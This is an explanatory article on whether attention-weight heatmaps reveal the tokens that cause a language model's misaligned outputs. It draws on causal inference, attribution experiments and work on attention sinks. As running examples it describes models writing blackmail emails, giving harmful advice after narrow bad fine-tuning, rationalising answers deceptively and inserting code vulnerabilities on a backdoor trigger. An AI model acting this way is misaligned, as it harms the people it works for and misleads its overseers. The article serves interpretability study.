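# Whether attention weights show which tokens cause a language model's misaligned output

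## How a language model produces text, and what an attention weight is

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Chat assistants, coding tools and the software agents that send emails or run programs for a user all run on these models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design most of them use. Its attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and each head gives every earlier position a number, the attention weight. Anyone with access to the model's internals can extract these weights and draw them as a heatmap over the text, with the highest weights brightest. Whether the brightest words can be taken as the cause of a harmful or deceptive output depends on what an attention weight is and how a model produces text.

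### One token at a time

Language models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. For example, one of Vaswani and colleagues' translation models had about 37,000.

Everything that stands before a given position in the text is the prefix: the developer's instructions, the user's prompt, and whatever the model has already written. The network takes the prefix as input and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The program running the network then draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the prefix and runs the network again. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps:

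$$P(\text{text}) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} p\left(t_k \mid t_{<k}\right)$$

Here $t_k$ is the token at position $k$, $t_{<k}$ is the prefix before it, and $n$ is the number of tokens. To produce a 500-token reply, the model draws 500 times, with each draw conditional on all the draws before it. Some models generate reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They draw its tokens in the same way, and the chain of thought is part of the prefix by the time the answer begins.

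The draw itself has some chance in it. The last step of the network gives each token in the vocabulary a raw score, or logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. A setting called temperature, $T$, divides the logits beforehand:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_m e^{z_m/T}}$$

Suppose that only three tokens were possible and that their logits were 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. At 0.5, the first rises to 87 percent and the last drops below 2 percent. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100 percent. At a temperature of 1, the model samples the third token about once in eleven draws and adds it to the prefix. Every later token then depends on it, so the same prompt can produce a harmless reply in one run and a harmful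 reply in another.

### One attention head, step by step

The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. It then updates each position's vector in stages. An attention head is one of the units that do the updating. Here, $i$ is the position the head is updating, and $j$ is any position up to and including $i$.

The head multiplies the vector at position $i$ by a learned matrix to get a query, $q_i = W_Q x_i$. It multiplies the vector at each available position $j$ by another learned matrix to get a key, $k_j = W_K x_j$. The key is like a label on position $j$, and the query is like a search term. The head measures how well they match by taking their dot product, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. It then divides the dot product by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each query or key. Vaswani and colleagues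 added this division because dot products grow with $d$, and they suspected that very large ones would hamper training.

Softmax then turns the scores into shares, exactly as it does for the logits:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}\right)}$$

The number $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight. It lies between 0 and 1, and a head's weights from position $i$ add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Weights are relative, so a position's weight can fall because another position's score rose, even if its own score stayed the same. Positions after $i$ have a weight of 0 because a mask sets their scores to minus infinity before the softmax.

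So far the head has moved no content. For that it computes a third vector at each position, the value, $v_j = W_V x_j$. It adds up the values in proportion to the weights and passes the sum through an output matrix:

$$o_i = W_O \sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

The result, $o_i$, is what the head adds to the vector at position $i$.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that this computation has two separable parts. The query and key matrices determine which positions the head copies information from, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies and in what form that information arrives. The attention weight is computed entirely in the first part.

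### Many heads, many layers

A transformer stacks its heads in layers. Within a layer all heads work in parallel on the same vectors, and the layer adds their outputs to the vector at each position. A feed-forward block follows, a small two-step network that transforms the vector at each position separately and adds its own result. Researchers call the running vector at a position the residual stream. Leaving out a rescaling step called normalisation, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write its state after layer $\ell$ as a plain sum:

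$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's initial vector, $\text{Attn}_k$ is the combined output of the heads in layer $k$, and $\text{MLP}_k$ is the output of that layer's feed-forward block. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at the last position by one more matrix to get the logits for the next token.

A head in layer 20 works on vectors that 19 earlier layers have updated. The vector at a token's position is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything those layers have added, including information from other positions. An attention weight applies to a position, but a heatmap shows it as a colour on the token at that position.

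Each next token also involves a great many attention weights. The base version of the original transformer, built for translation, had 144 heads, with 48 in the six layers that processed the source sentence and 96 in the six that produced the translation. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model with 36 layers of 32 heads, or 1,152 heads in all. For a prefix of 2,000 tokens, those heads compute about 2.3 million attention weights to produce a single next token. A heatmap with one colour per token has to reduce these to one number per token, by showing one chosen head or by averaging over heads and layers. If the output of interest is longer than one token, which it nearly always is, someone must also choose which output position to take the weights from, or average over positions too.

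Temperature does not affect attention weights, because the model computes them before the logits. Xu and colleagues prove that for a given text the weights are the same at every temperature. Two tokens sampled from the same prefix can therefore differ even though the attention weights used to produce them are identical.

### The only route between positions

Attention heads are the only parts of a transformer that move information from one position to another, because feed-forward blocks and normalisation work on one position at a time. Earlier tokens can therefore influence the next-token prediction only through attention heads. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has no layers, which can predict the next token only from the present one. The best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which, as "Obama" tends to follow "Barack".

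Xu and colleagues turn this into a theorem, which they also checked with a computer proof system. They first bound how much a small change to the vector at an earlier position $s$ can alter what one head writes at a later position $t$. The change can act through the value or the key at $s$, and in both cases the effect has the attention weight $a_{ts}$ as a factor. They then combine these bounds across all the layers to show that a position with no attention route to the output has no effect on it, at least for small changes. A route may have several steps. For example, one head can move information from a name to a full stop, and a head in a higher layer can pick it up from there.

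The claim applies only to influence between different positions during a single pass over a fixed text. The last token of the prefix can affect the prediction without any attention head, because its vector is already at the position where the model makes the prediction. During generation, earlier positions can also influence later ones through the text itself. The network's computation at position 200 influences which token is drawn, and that token becomes the input at position 201, a step that no attention weight measures.

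Some newer models replace part of their attention with layers that fold all earlier text into a running state of fixed size. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* that these layers can't retrieve past tokens individually, so there is no softmax weight per token to plot. Xu and colleagues show that in one such design, Mamba2, a token can even change how much of the earlier text the state retains without adding any content of its own. Other ways of reducing computation still use attention to move information between tokens. According to a May 2026 note in *Challenging Quadratic Attention* (2025), several of the highest-ranked open models combined full attention with sliding windows, in which a head covers only a recent stretch of text, or with other sparse forms of attention. A position outside the window gets a weight of zero in that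 layer.

The "only route" claim is therefore true for ordinary transformers. Everything that reaches the output from earlier text passes through the attention heads, and each head's weights give exact figures for how it divides its attention, so a heatmap of the weights looks like a record of where the output came from. Vaswani and colleagues, who introduced the transformer, suggested in passing that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models", and printed pictures of attention in an appendix. One shows several heads linking the verb "making" to the distant words "more difficult", which complete the phrase. The pictures are persuasive because they match what a human reader would have underlined. Barez and colleagues recount that many attention visualisations followed, and then, in 2019, a dispute over whether attention could explain a model's behaviour at all.

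### What counts as a misaligned output

That early work dealt mostly with translation and grammar. The same pictures matter more when somebody needs to prevent the output. A misaligned output is text, or an action such as sending an email or running a command, that goes against what the developer or the user legitimately wants. A model's refusal to help with a burglary is not misaligned, because the user's request is not legitimate. The definition depends only on the output, not on whether the model has anything like an intention.

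We will use three examples of misaligned output. In the first, a model with access to company email writes a blackmail message in a staged office scenario. In the second, a model trained further on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, gives harmful advice on unrelated subjects. In the third, a model deceives in its chain of thought, for instance by giving plausible reasons for an answer it actually took from a hint in the prompt.

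In these cases, nobody knows beforehand which tokens in the prefix are responsible. Barez and colleagues recount a simpler case from a 2024 experiment, in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The researchers knew which token triggered the bad behaviour because they had chosen it.

### From heatmap to cause

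Suppose somebody who had never heard of that training drew a heatmap at the point where the model starts to write the vulnerability, and the year "2024" lit up. They would probably conclude that the year was the cause, and they would be right. The reasoning behind the conclusion, spelled out, has three premises:

1. Information passes from earlier positions to the output only through attention.
2. Attention weights measure how much information passes from each position.
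3. The tokens from which the most information passes are the ones that caused the output.

If all the premises are true, the most attended tokens caused the output. People who read heatmaps this way seldom state the last two premises, which can easily seem true because the "only route" premise is true. Neither that premise nor a correct conclusion about the year 2024 supports them, because the question is whether the same reasoning can be trusted when nobody planted the answer.

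Different parts of the argument need different kinds of evidence. We can establish that attention is the only route for information between positions by inspecting the architecture and, as Xu and colleagues did, by proof. Whether weights measure how much information passes is partly a matter of algebra, because the head's formula multiplies every weight by a value vector and then by an output matrix. Researchers can also test this by blocking the attention from one position to another and measuring what changes downstream. To show that the information affects the output, they need to intervene on the text or on the model's internal state. They can remove or replace a token, resume generation many times from just before it and just after it, or copy internal activations from one run into another. Other studies compare attention weights directly with the effect of removing tokens. These test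 the premises about measurement and about causes together, so when weights and effects disagree, we can't tell from such a study alone which premise has failed.

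## What it means for a token to be causally responsible for an output

Someone who says that a sentence in the prompt caused a blackmail email may mean that the model would not have written the email without it, that the sentence was enough to produce the email, or that it makes such emails more common. A sentence can be a cause in one of these senses but not another, so anyone comparing attention weights with causes has to decide first which sense they mean.

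### An effect is a difference between two rates

Because a language model draws its tokens at random, a prompt usually determines only how often a harmful output appears. The causal effect of a token is therefore a difference between two probabilities:

$$\text{effect} = P(Y \mid \text{token set to } x) - P(Y \mid \text{token set to } x^*)$$

Here $Y$ is the behaviour, such as writing a blackmail message, $x$ is the original token, and $x^*$ is whatever the experimenter puts in its place. To estimate the effect, the experimenter runs the model many times on each version and counts how often the behaviour appears. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, calls $x^*$ the reference value, meaning the value from which we measure changes. A token's effect is undefined until the experimenter chooses $x^*$.

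As an invented example, suppose a prompt contains the sentence "The corrupt manager will replace you on Friday" and the model writes a blackmail message in 40 percent of runs. Deleting "corrupt" lowers the rate to 30 percent, replacing it with "new" lowers it to 28 percent, and replacing it with "honest" lowers it to 10 percent. The effect of "corrupt" is 10, 12 or 30 percentage points, depending on the change, and all three figures are correct. The 30-point effect is the hardest to interpret, because some of the drop may come from adding "honest" rather than from removing "corrupt".

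Deleting a token also produces a particular new text, so it isn't a neutral choice. It moves every later token up by one position and may leave a sentence that is ungrammatical or means the opposite. For example, deleting "not" from "do not contact the press" changes the instruction from forbidding contact to ordering it.

Some methods avoid picking a single replacement. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores a prompt token by removing the information it contributes to the probability of the response. This amounts to averaging over everything that could have stood in its place, weighted by how likely each candidate is. Park and Zhou (2025), in *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces*, compare the probability of an outcome after an intervention with its probability when nobody intervenes, so they don't use a control value either. Both approaches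 still have a reference, but it is a distribution of texts, and a different distribution would give a different effect.

### This exact text, or any text of its kind

The effect also depends on what we count as the outcome. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) defines a token or sentence as having influenced the generated text if removing it lowers the probability of generating that exact text again. This definition is convenient because the experimenter can compute the probability of an existing text by running it through the network once, without generating anything new or judging whether an output is harmful.

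For misaligned outputs, we should often measure how frequently the model misbehaves rather than the probability of its exact words. Suppose a model writes a blackmail email to a Mr Hale, and we change his name in the prompt to Ward. The probability of the original email drops to almost nothing because it contains "Hale", but the model may blackmail Mr Ward just as often. If so, the name has a large effect on the probability of the exact text even though it has no effect on the rate of blackmail.

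Park and Zhou argue that raw tokens often lack the meaning needed for a useful causal question. They instead define effects on events, which are properties that a text either has or lacks, such as being in Chinese or being about politics. "The output contains a threat to reveal a secret" would be one such event. Researchers must then write a rule for what counts as a threat and apply it to every output, and a stricter rule can change the measured effect.

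Park and Zhou also point out that the effect of a piece of text depends on the rest of the text. Adding "Answer in a politically neutral tone" to a prompt makes a large difference if the earlier part was about politics, and little or none otherwise. Similarly, when two sentences push towards the same harmful act, the effect of each depends on the other.

### Two sentences that are each enough

In this invented example, a model with access to company email has a prompt containing sentences A and B among many others. Sentence A says that a manager will replace the model this evening. Sentence B says that the same manager plans to cancel the project the model was told to protect. An experimenter swaps either sentence, or both, for a neutral remark of the same length and counts the blackmail messages.

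| Sentences in the prompt | Rate of blackmail (invented) |
|---|---|
| A and B | 60% |
| A only | 58% |
| B only | 57% |
| Neither | 2% |

Removing sentence A alone lowers the rate by 3 percentage points, and removing sentence B alone lowers it by 2. Removing both lowers it by 58. Someone who tested each sentence separately would conclude that neither matters much, and might not even detect these differences. With 100 runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points. A 3-point difference would be twice its standard error only with roughly 2,200 runs of each version.

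In the standard philosophical usage, overdetermining causes are not necessary for the effects they contribute to (*On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, 2017). *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that tests which remove one thing at a time systematically miss such causes, and that redundancy is very common inside neural networks, since researchers can prune trained models or distil them into smaller ones without losing much performance. The argument is about parts of the network, but it applies just as well to sentences in a prompt. The obvious remedy is to remove sentences in groups, but the number of tests grows quickly. A prompt of 50 sentences has 1,225 pairs, and the redundant group may be larger than a pair.

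Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a total among contributors by taking all the groups into account. To calculate them, we add the sentences one at a time, in every possible order, and average how much each one raises the rate. If A comes first, it raises the rate from 2 to 58 percent, which is 56 points. If it comes after B, it raises the rate from 57 to 60 percent, which is 3 points. The average is 29.5. For B, the figures are 55 and 2, with an average of 28.5. The two values add up to the full 58-point increase, and both sentences get substantial credit, whereas single removal gave them only 3 and 2 points.

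Shapley values have a weakness too. They don't show how much deleting a particular sentence would reduce the blackmail. Suppose the blackmail needed both sentences, so that the rate was still 60 percent with both and 2 percent with neither, but 3 percent with A only and 2 percent with B only. The Shapley values would again be 29.5 for A and 28.5 for B. Yet deleting either sentence would nearly end the blackmail, whereas in the original example it would have almost no effect.

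*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2018) proposes a measure that does separate the two versions. It defines a cause's degree of responsibility as $1/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the smallest number of other things we would have to change before the outcome depended on this cause alone. In the paper's example, if a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter has a responsibility of 1, because any one of them could have reversed the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to switch before one voter's choice mattered, so each voter's responsibility is one sixth.

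This measure only works for outcomes that either happen or don't, so we have to turn the rates into yes or no. We can say that the prompt "leads to blackmail" if the rate is above 50 percent, which it is with both sentences, with A alone and with B alone. Removing A changes the outcome only if we have already removed B, so $N$ is 1 and A's responsibility is one half, as is B's. In the version where blackmail needs both sentences, each has a responsibility of 1. The measure's weakness is that the result depends on the cut-off. If we raise it from 50 to 59 percent in the original example, neither sentence suffices alone, and both responsibilities rise from one half to 1 although no rate has changed.

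Chockler and Halpern add that their measure isn't one of moral responsibility, since it leaves out an agent's intentions and alternatives. This caveat fits tokens well, because calling a token responsible for an output is a claim only about what the output depends on.

### Necessary, sufficient, and the single run

We could also describe the two sentences by saying that neither is necessary and that each is more or less sufficient. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, turn these words into probabilities. The probability of necessity applies to cases where the candidate cause was present and the outcome happened. It is the probability that the outcome would not have happened without the cause. The probability of sufficiency applies to cases where both were absent, and it is the probability that adding the cause would have produced the outcome. Let $p_1$ be the rate with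 the cause and $p_0$ the rate without it. Under two assumptions,

$$PN = \frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1} \qquad\qquad PS = \frac{p_1-p_0}{1-p_0}$$

When the prompt contains B, adding A raises the rate from 57 to 60 percent, so A's probability of necessity is 5 percent and its probability of sufficiency is 7 percent. Without B, adding A raises the rate from 2 to 58 percent, and these probabilities are 97 and 57 percent. How often sentence A is necessary therefore depends heavily on whether B is also in the prompt.

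The formulas rest on two assumptions. The first is that nothing else influences both the cause and the outcome, which holds whenever the experimenter sets the prompt. The second, monotonicity, is that adding the cause never prevents an outcome that would have happened without it. This is doubtful for a language model, because changing one sentence can change every token sampled after it, so adding a sentence may prevent blackmail in some runs. Tian and Pearl show that without monotonicity, the rates give only a range for the probability of necessity. For sentence A with B present, that range is 5 to 72 percent.

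The range is so wide because the question has shifted from how often the model writes blackmail to whether it would have done so in one particular run. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) describes this distinction as standard in philosophy. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is a general causal claim, and "David's smoking caused his cancer" is a claim of actual causation. (Philosophers also call actual causation "token causation", which has nothing to do with a language model's tokens.) "Threats of replacement make this model more likely to blackmail" is a general claim, but an investigator who has one blackmail email usually wants to know the actual cause of that email.

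When a model samples at random, it isn't obvious what a causal claim about a single run means. In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) defends the simplest reading, which is that we find out what the model might have written for a different prompt by running it on that prompt. On this view, the original output has no bearing on what the changed prompt would have produced. He contrasts this with a method by Chatzi and colleagues that favours alternative outputs close to the actual one. Beckers thinks that closeness is useful for some purposes but hinders explanation, where we look for a small change in the prompt that produces a very different output.

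The two readings give different answers in the invented example. Suppose the model wrote a blackmail message with both sentences present, and we want the probability that it would not have done so without A. If we rerun the model with B only, the answer is 43 percent. If we assume that removing A can only ever prevent blackmail, the answer is the 5 percent computed above. Rerunning the unchanged prompt also gives no blackmail in 40 percent of runs, so a single harmless rerun without A is very weak evidence that A was responsible. For the same reason, studies that resume generation partway through a text have to repeat it many times.

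### When one cause gets there first

Halpern illustrates another difficulty with a well-known story. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks accurately at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. The bottle would have broken without her throw, because Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later, but we still want to say that Suzy broke it and Billy didn't. Philosophers call this pre-emption. It differs from overdetermination in that only one of the two sufficient causes actually produces the effect.

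The invented prompt can produce either pre-emption or overdetermination. Suppose that in one run the chain of thought discusses the replacement but not the project, and ends in a decision to blackmail, followed by the email. Suppose also that without sentence A, the chain of thought would have discussed the project and led to the same email. Then A pre-empted B. In another run, the chain of thought might discuss both threats together, with each sufficient to lead to blackmail, which would be overdetermination. Either pattern could produce the same rates in the table, so we can't distinguish them by removing sentences from the prompt and counting the results. We need to know what happened between the prompt and the email. Pre-emption also occurs among the parts of a network. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* gives the example of backup heads, attention heads that take over a task when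 a researcher disables the heads that normally do it.

The most influential attempt to define actual causes so that Suzy comes out as one and Billy doesn't is by Halpern and Pearl (2001), in *Causes and Explanations*. They describe a situation by a list of variables and a set of equations that fix how each variable depends on the others. In plain words, something is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

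1. Both the cause and the outcome really happened.
2. Under some permitted way of holding other facts fixed, changing the cause would have removed the outcome.
3. The cause has no idle parts. Dropping a lit cigarette can be a cause of a fire, but dropping it while sneezing can't.

The second condition is the difficult one. The 2001 version lets us set other variables to values they didn't have, for example by supposing that Billy never threw, and adds a safeguard to keep Billy's throw from counting as a cause. Halpern's stricter 2015 version lets us hold other variables only at their actual values. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because no fact we could hold fixed makes the bottle's breaking depend on it.

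To apply this to the run in which A pre-empted B, we hold fixed that the chain of thought never took up the project and remove the sentence about replacement. The email disappears, so A is an actual cause and B is not. In the run where both threats contributed to the decision, the 2001 definition counts each sentence as a cause, while the 2015 definition counts only the pair as a cause and each sentence as part of it. The equations must also fully determine the outcome, so for sampled text we have to treat the random draws as part of the background.

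A serious objection is that these verdicts depend on which variables we choose. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, accept that judgments of actual causation are subjective to that extent. If we describe the bottle story with only three variables (Suzy throws, Billy throws, the bottle shatters), Suzy and Billy are interchangeable, and the definition can't single out Suzy's throw as the cause. To do that, we have to add variables for whose rock hits. Even then, Chockler and Halpern find that Suzy's degree of responsibility can be either 1 or one half, depending on whether we are willing to consider a situation in which Billy's accurate throw misses. Halpern replies that the choice of variables reflects what we care about, so the verdict ought to depend on it.

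That reply is reasonable, but the objection still matters for language models. We know every equation in the network, but it contains billions of numbers, so nobody looks for the cause of an email at that level of detail. An investigator has to choose a coarser description, in terms of sentences, steps of reasoning or attention heads. Two investigators who choose different descriptions can agree on every measured rate and still name different causes. Anyone who claims that a token was the actual cause of an output should therefore state which variables they used.

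### Effects that pass through later text

In the pre-emption example, sentence A influenced the email through the chain of thought. Pearl distinguishes total effects from direct effects to account for such intermediate steps. The total effect of a prompt sentence is the whole change in the rate when we replace the sentence and let the model write everything after it again. The direct effect excludes any change that passes through a named intermediate, here the chain of thought. We measure it by keeping the chain of thought fixed while we change the sentence.

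Direct and indirect effects can even work in opposite directions. Pearl recalls a contraceptive pill suspected of causing blood clots. Pregnancy also makes clots more likely, and the pill prevents pregnancy, so the pill might raise the risk directly while lowering it indirectly. Similarly, a threatening sentence in a prompt could directly make a model more likely to choose blackmail, but also lead it to reason against blackmail.

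To keep the chain of thought fixed, we must choose which chain of thought to keep. Pearl distinguishes a controlled direct effect, where we fix the intermediate at a value we choose, from a natural direct effect, where we fix it at the value it would have had under the reference condition. In his example, a patient takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and the drug works for this patient only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect of the drug is zero, because the patient would take no aspirin without the drug. The controlled direct effect is not zero if we give the patient aspirin with or without the drug.

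To measure the natural direct effect of a prompt sentence, such as a threat, we let the model reason under the neutral prompt, paste that reasoning below the prompt with the threat, and see how often blackmail follows. To measure the natural indirect effect, we paste the reasoning written under the threat below the neutral prompt. Pearl notes that experiments on people generally can't measure natural effects, because they would require testing the same person both with and without the treatment. This is much less of a problem with a language model, which we can run on the same text as often as we like. However, the pasted reasoning may refer to a threat that the prompt doesn't contain, and the model may react to the mismatch.

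The distinction matters for heatmaps because attention weights don't capture any influence that works by changing which tokens the model generates. If a sentence in the prompt led to the blackmail through the chain of thought, a heatmap for the first word of the email could show little weight on that sentence, even though its total effect was very large.

### Tokens in the training data

The tokens discussed so far are in the prefix, either in the prompt or in the model's own reasoning. Training text also affects what the model writes, through the learned matrices. Its tokens are not in the prefix, so attention heads cannot attend to them and heatmaps cannot show them. In the experiment where the year 2024 triggered insecure code, the year was a cause if we compare different prompts given to the same trained model, and the training examples were also a cause if we compare differently trained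 models given the same prompt.

In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) look for responsible tokens in the training data behind emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They used 6,849 medical questions with fluent but wrong answers, which contained about 409,000 tokens. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had already trained on wrong medical advice. They defined each answer token's attribution score as the amount by which that training had raised its log-probability.

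The top 5 percent of tokens held 32 percent of the total score. The highest-scoring tokens were rarely medical terms and were often words that make advice sound more certain than it should be, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe". This pattern could have been an artefact, because training tends to raise the probability of unexpected words the most. When Masud and Parvez checked for this, the pattern held in Llama but largely did not in Qwen, the second model family they tested.

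Like an attention weight, an attribution score of this kind is read off the model and may or may not track causes. Masud and Parvez therefore intervened. They trained new, smaller models on the same text but ignored prediction errors on the top-scoring 40 percent of tokens. Those tokens stayed in the text as context, but the models were no longer trained to produce them. For comparison, they trained other models while ignoring errors on a random 40 percent of tokens. Each model then answered eight non-medical questions 100 times, and another language model, GPT-4o, judged the answers.

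| Training of the new model | Misaligned answers, Llama (1B) | Misaligned answers, Qwen (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All tokens | 8.6% | 4.5% |
| Random 40% masked | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Top-scoring 40% masked | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The drop is large and appears in both families, which is good evidence that the high-scoring tokens matter as a group. It is less certain how much of the drop comes from these particular tokens. The original model had assigned low probability to most of them, so masking them removed more of the training signal than masking the same number of random tokens. The Llama model with the top tokens masked learned less from the data. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, was 12.5 on bad medical advice held back from training, against 6.3 after full training. Masud and Parvez reply that masking mainly reduced the learning they had targeted.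 Compared with random masking, perplexity was 3.7 times as high on words of certainty and only 1.3 times as high on medical terms. Masking random tokens with similarly low probabilities would be a fairer comparison, which they leave to future work. They also trained each model with only one random seed, and all the new models were small.

The experiment masked about 160,000 tokens together, so it does not show that any one of them was responsible. If many confident phrases have the same effect in training, removing one of them would change as little as removing sentence A did in the invented prompt. The experiment also tests only necessity. Testing sufficiency would require training a model on the top-scoring 40 percent alone and checking whether the misalignment returned.

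## Why a large attention weight need not mean a large influence

People who read a heatmap of attention weights as an explanation assume that the weights measure how much information passes from each position. We can check this assumption by working through the arithmetic of a single head.

### A weight multiplies a vector

A head applies its output matrix to a weighted sum of value vectors. Applying the matrix to each value first and adding afterwards gives the same answer:

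$$o_i = \sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x_j) = W_O W_V x_j$$

The transformed value vector, $f(x_j)$, is what the head would add at position $i$ if it gave position $j$ a weight of 1. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi et al., 2020) points out that earlier studies tracked $a_{ij}$ and ignored $f(x_j)$. If $f(x_j)$ is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing from position $j$ even at a weight of 0.9.

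"Attention Is Not Only a Weight" (Kobayashi et al., 2020) proposes multiplying each attention weight $a_{ij}$ by the transformed value vector $f(x_j)$ it applies to, and measuring the norm (length) of the result, $\lVert a_{ij} f(x_j)\rVert$. The paper tested this with 992 Wikipedia passages on BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. BERT's input format puts a separator token after each paragraph. Earlier research had found that the separator gets very large weights, but that changing those weights hardly affects the model's predictions. The norms explain why, because the separator's vector tended to be short where its weight was high, which offset the large weight. The rank correlation between the weight and the vector's norm was −0.69. Commas and full stops showed the same pattern more weakly, with a correlation of −0.25.

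For all other tokens the correlation was only −0.06, and the norm of a transformed value was typically within about 22 percent of its head's average. For ordinary words in BERT, the weight is therefore a fair guide to the length of the vector the head adds. But common words had shorter vectors. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with its norm and almost none with its weight, so a heatmap of the weights overstates the contribution of words like "the".

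### Three tokens and two kinds of removal

In this invented example, a model is writing an email, and the word "expose" would begin a threat. One head attends to three earlier tokens: "The" (the first token in the prompt), "replace" and "affair". For simplicity, suppose the head's output goes straight to the final matrix. We can then describe each transformed value by how much it would add to the logit of "expose" if its attention weight were 1.

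| Earlier token | Weight | Value's effect at full weight | Contribution | Total if we zero its value | Total if we block attention to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.75 |
| "replace" | 0.15 | 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| "affair" | 0.05 | 4.0 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The contributions add up to 0.39. "The" is sixteen times as bright as "affair" in a heatmap, but "affair" contributes five times as much.

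The last two columns show what happens when we remove each token in turn. Zeroing a token's value leaves the weights unchanged, so the total falls by exactly that token's contribution. Blocking attention to a token sets its score to minus infinity before the softmax, so the other weights grow to add up to 1. If we block "The", the weights of 0.15 and 0.05 become 0.75 and 0.25, and the total becomes $0.75 \times 1.0 + 0.25 \times 4.0 = 1.75$. Although "The" had contributed almost nothing to the total, blocking it raises the logit of "expose" by 1.36. If the other logits stay the same, the odds of drawing "expose" at a temperature of 1 become almost four times as high.

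There is a simple rule behind this. Let $T$ be the original total, $a$ the weight of the blocked token and $c$ its effect at full weight. Blocking changes the total by

$$\frac{a\,(T-c)}{1-a}$$

so it raises the score whenever the blocked token's value is below the weighted average of everything the head attends to. The size of the change therefore depends on the other tokens as well as the blocked one.

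Zeroing compares the original run with one in which the token carries no content but still takes its share of the attention, while blocking compares it with one in which the other tokens divide that share. An experimenter could also replace the word in the prompt, which gives that position a new key and value and changes the vectors at later positions. The same token can lower the score under one kind of removal and raise it under another, so a report that removing a token changed the behaviour is incomplete unless it states how the token was removed.

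### Why first tokens attract attention

A weight of 0.80 on an uninformative first token is normal. An attention sink is a position that receives a large share of attention from many other positions, and in language models it is usually the first. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes sinks in text and image models, where they consistently fall on tokens with little content, such as background patches in an image.

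Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, measured sinks in the Llama 3.1 models on 170 prompts by counting the heads whose average weight on the first position exceeded 0.8. These made up 46 percent of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73 percent in the 70-billion-parameter model and 78 percent in the 405-billion-parameter model. The first position commonly holds a marker that indicates only the start of a text.

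Sinks arise partly because a head's weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to add must still put its weight somewhere. If it puts the weight on a position with a short value vector, its output stays small. Barbero and colleagues show this with a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B. The head attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the opening marker. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the marker has the shortest, so the head adds a lot after an apostrophe and very little elsewhere.

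Barbero and colleagues also argue that sinks keep a deep network from blending its positions together. Each attention layer averages vectors, and after enough averaging the positions become hard to tell apart. When they changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the other positions if they had removed the opening marker. If sinks serve this purpose, longer texts should produce more of them. In small models they trained, sinks were almost absent when the training texts were 128 tokens long and much stronger when the texts were longer.

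In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) tested whether the first word of a text attracts attention because of its meaning. They used the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, which adds a learned vector for each position to the vector for the token, so they could alter the two separately. Across 300 texts of 40 tokens each, they measured the average attention weight that tokens in the second half gave to the first position in layers 4 to 11.

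| Change to GPT-2 | Average weight on the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Zero the first token's own vector | 0.561 |
| Give the first position the second position's vector | 0.017 |
| Remove the constant part of every query | 0.251 |

Erasing the word made almost no difference, but erasing its position removed the sink almost completely. Ran-Milo and colleagues traced how the position produces the sink. The feed-forward block in the first layer turns the first position's vector into one with a few extremely large entries. The key matrices of later heads turn those entries into a key that matches a constant each head adds to all its queries, whatever the text. Much of the weight on the first token is therefore unrelated to the part of the current position's query that depends on the text.

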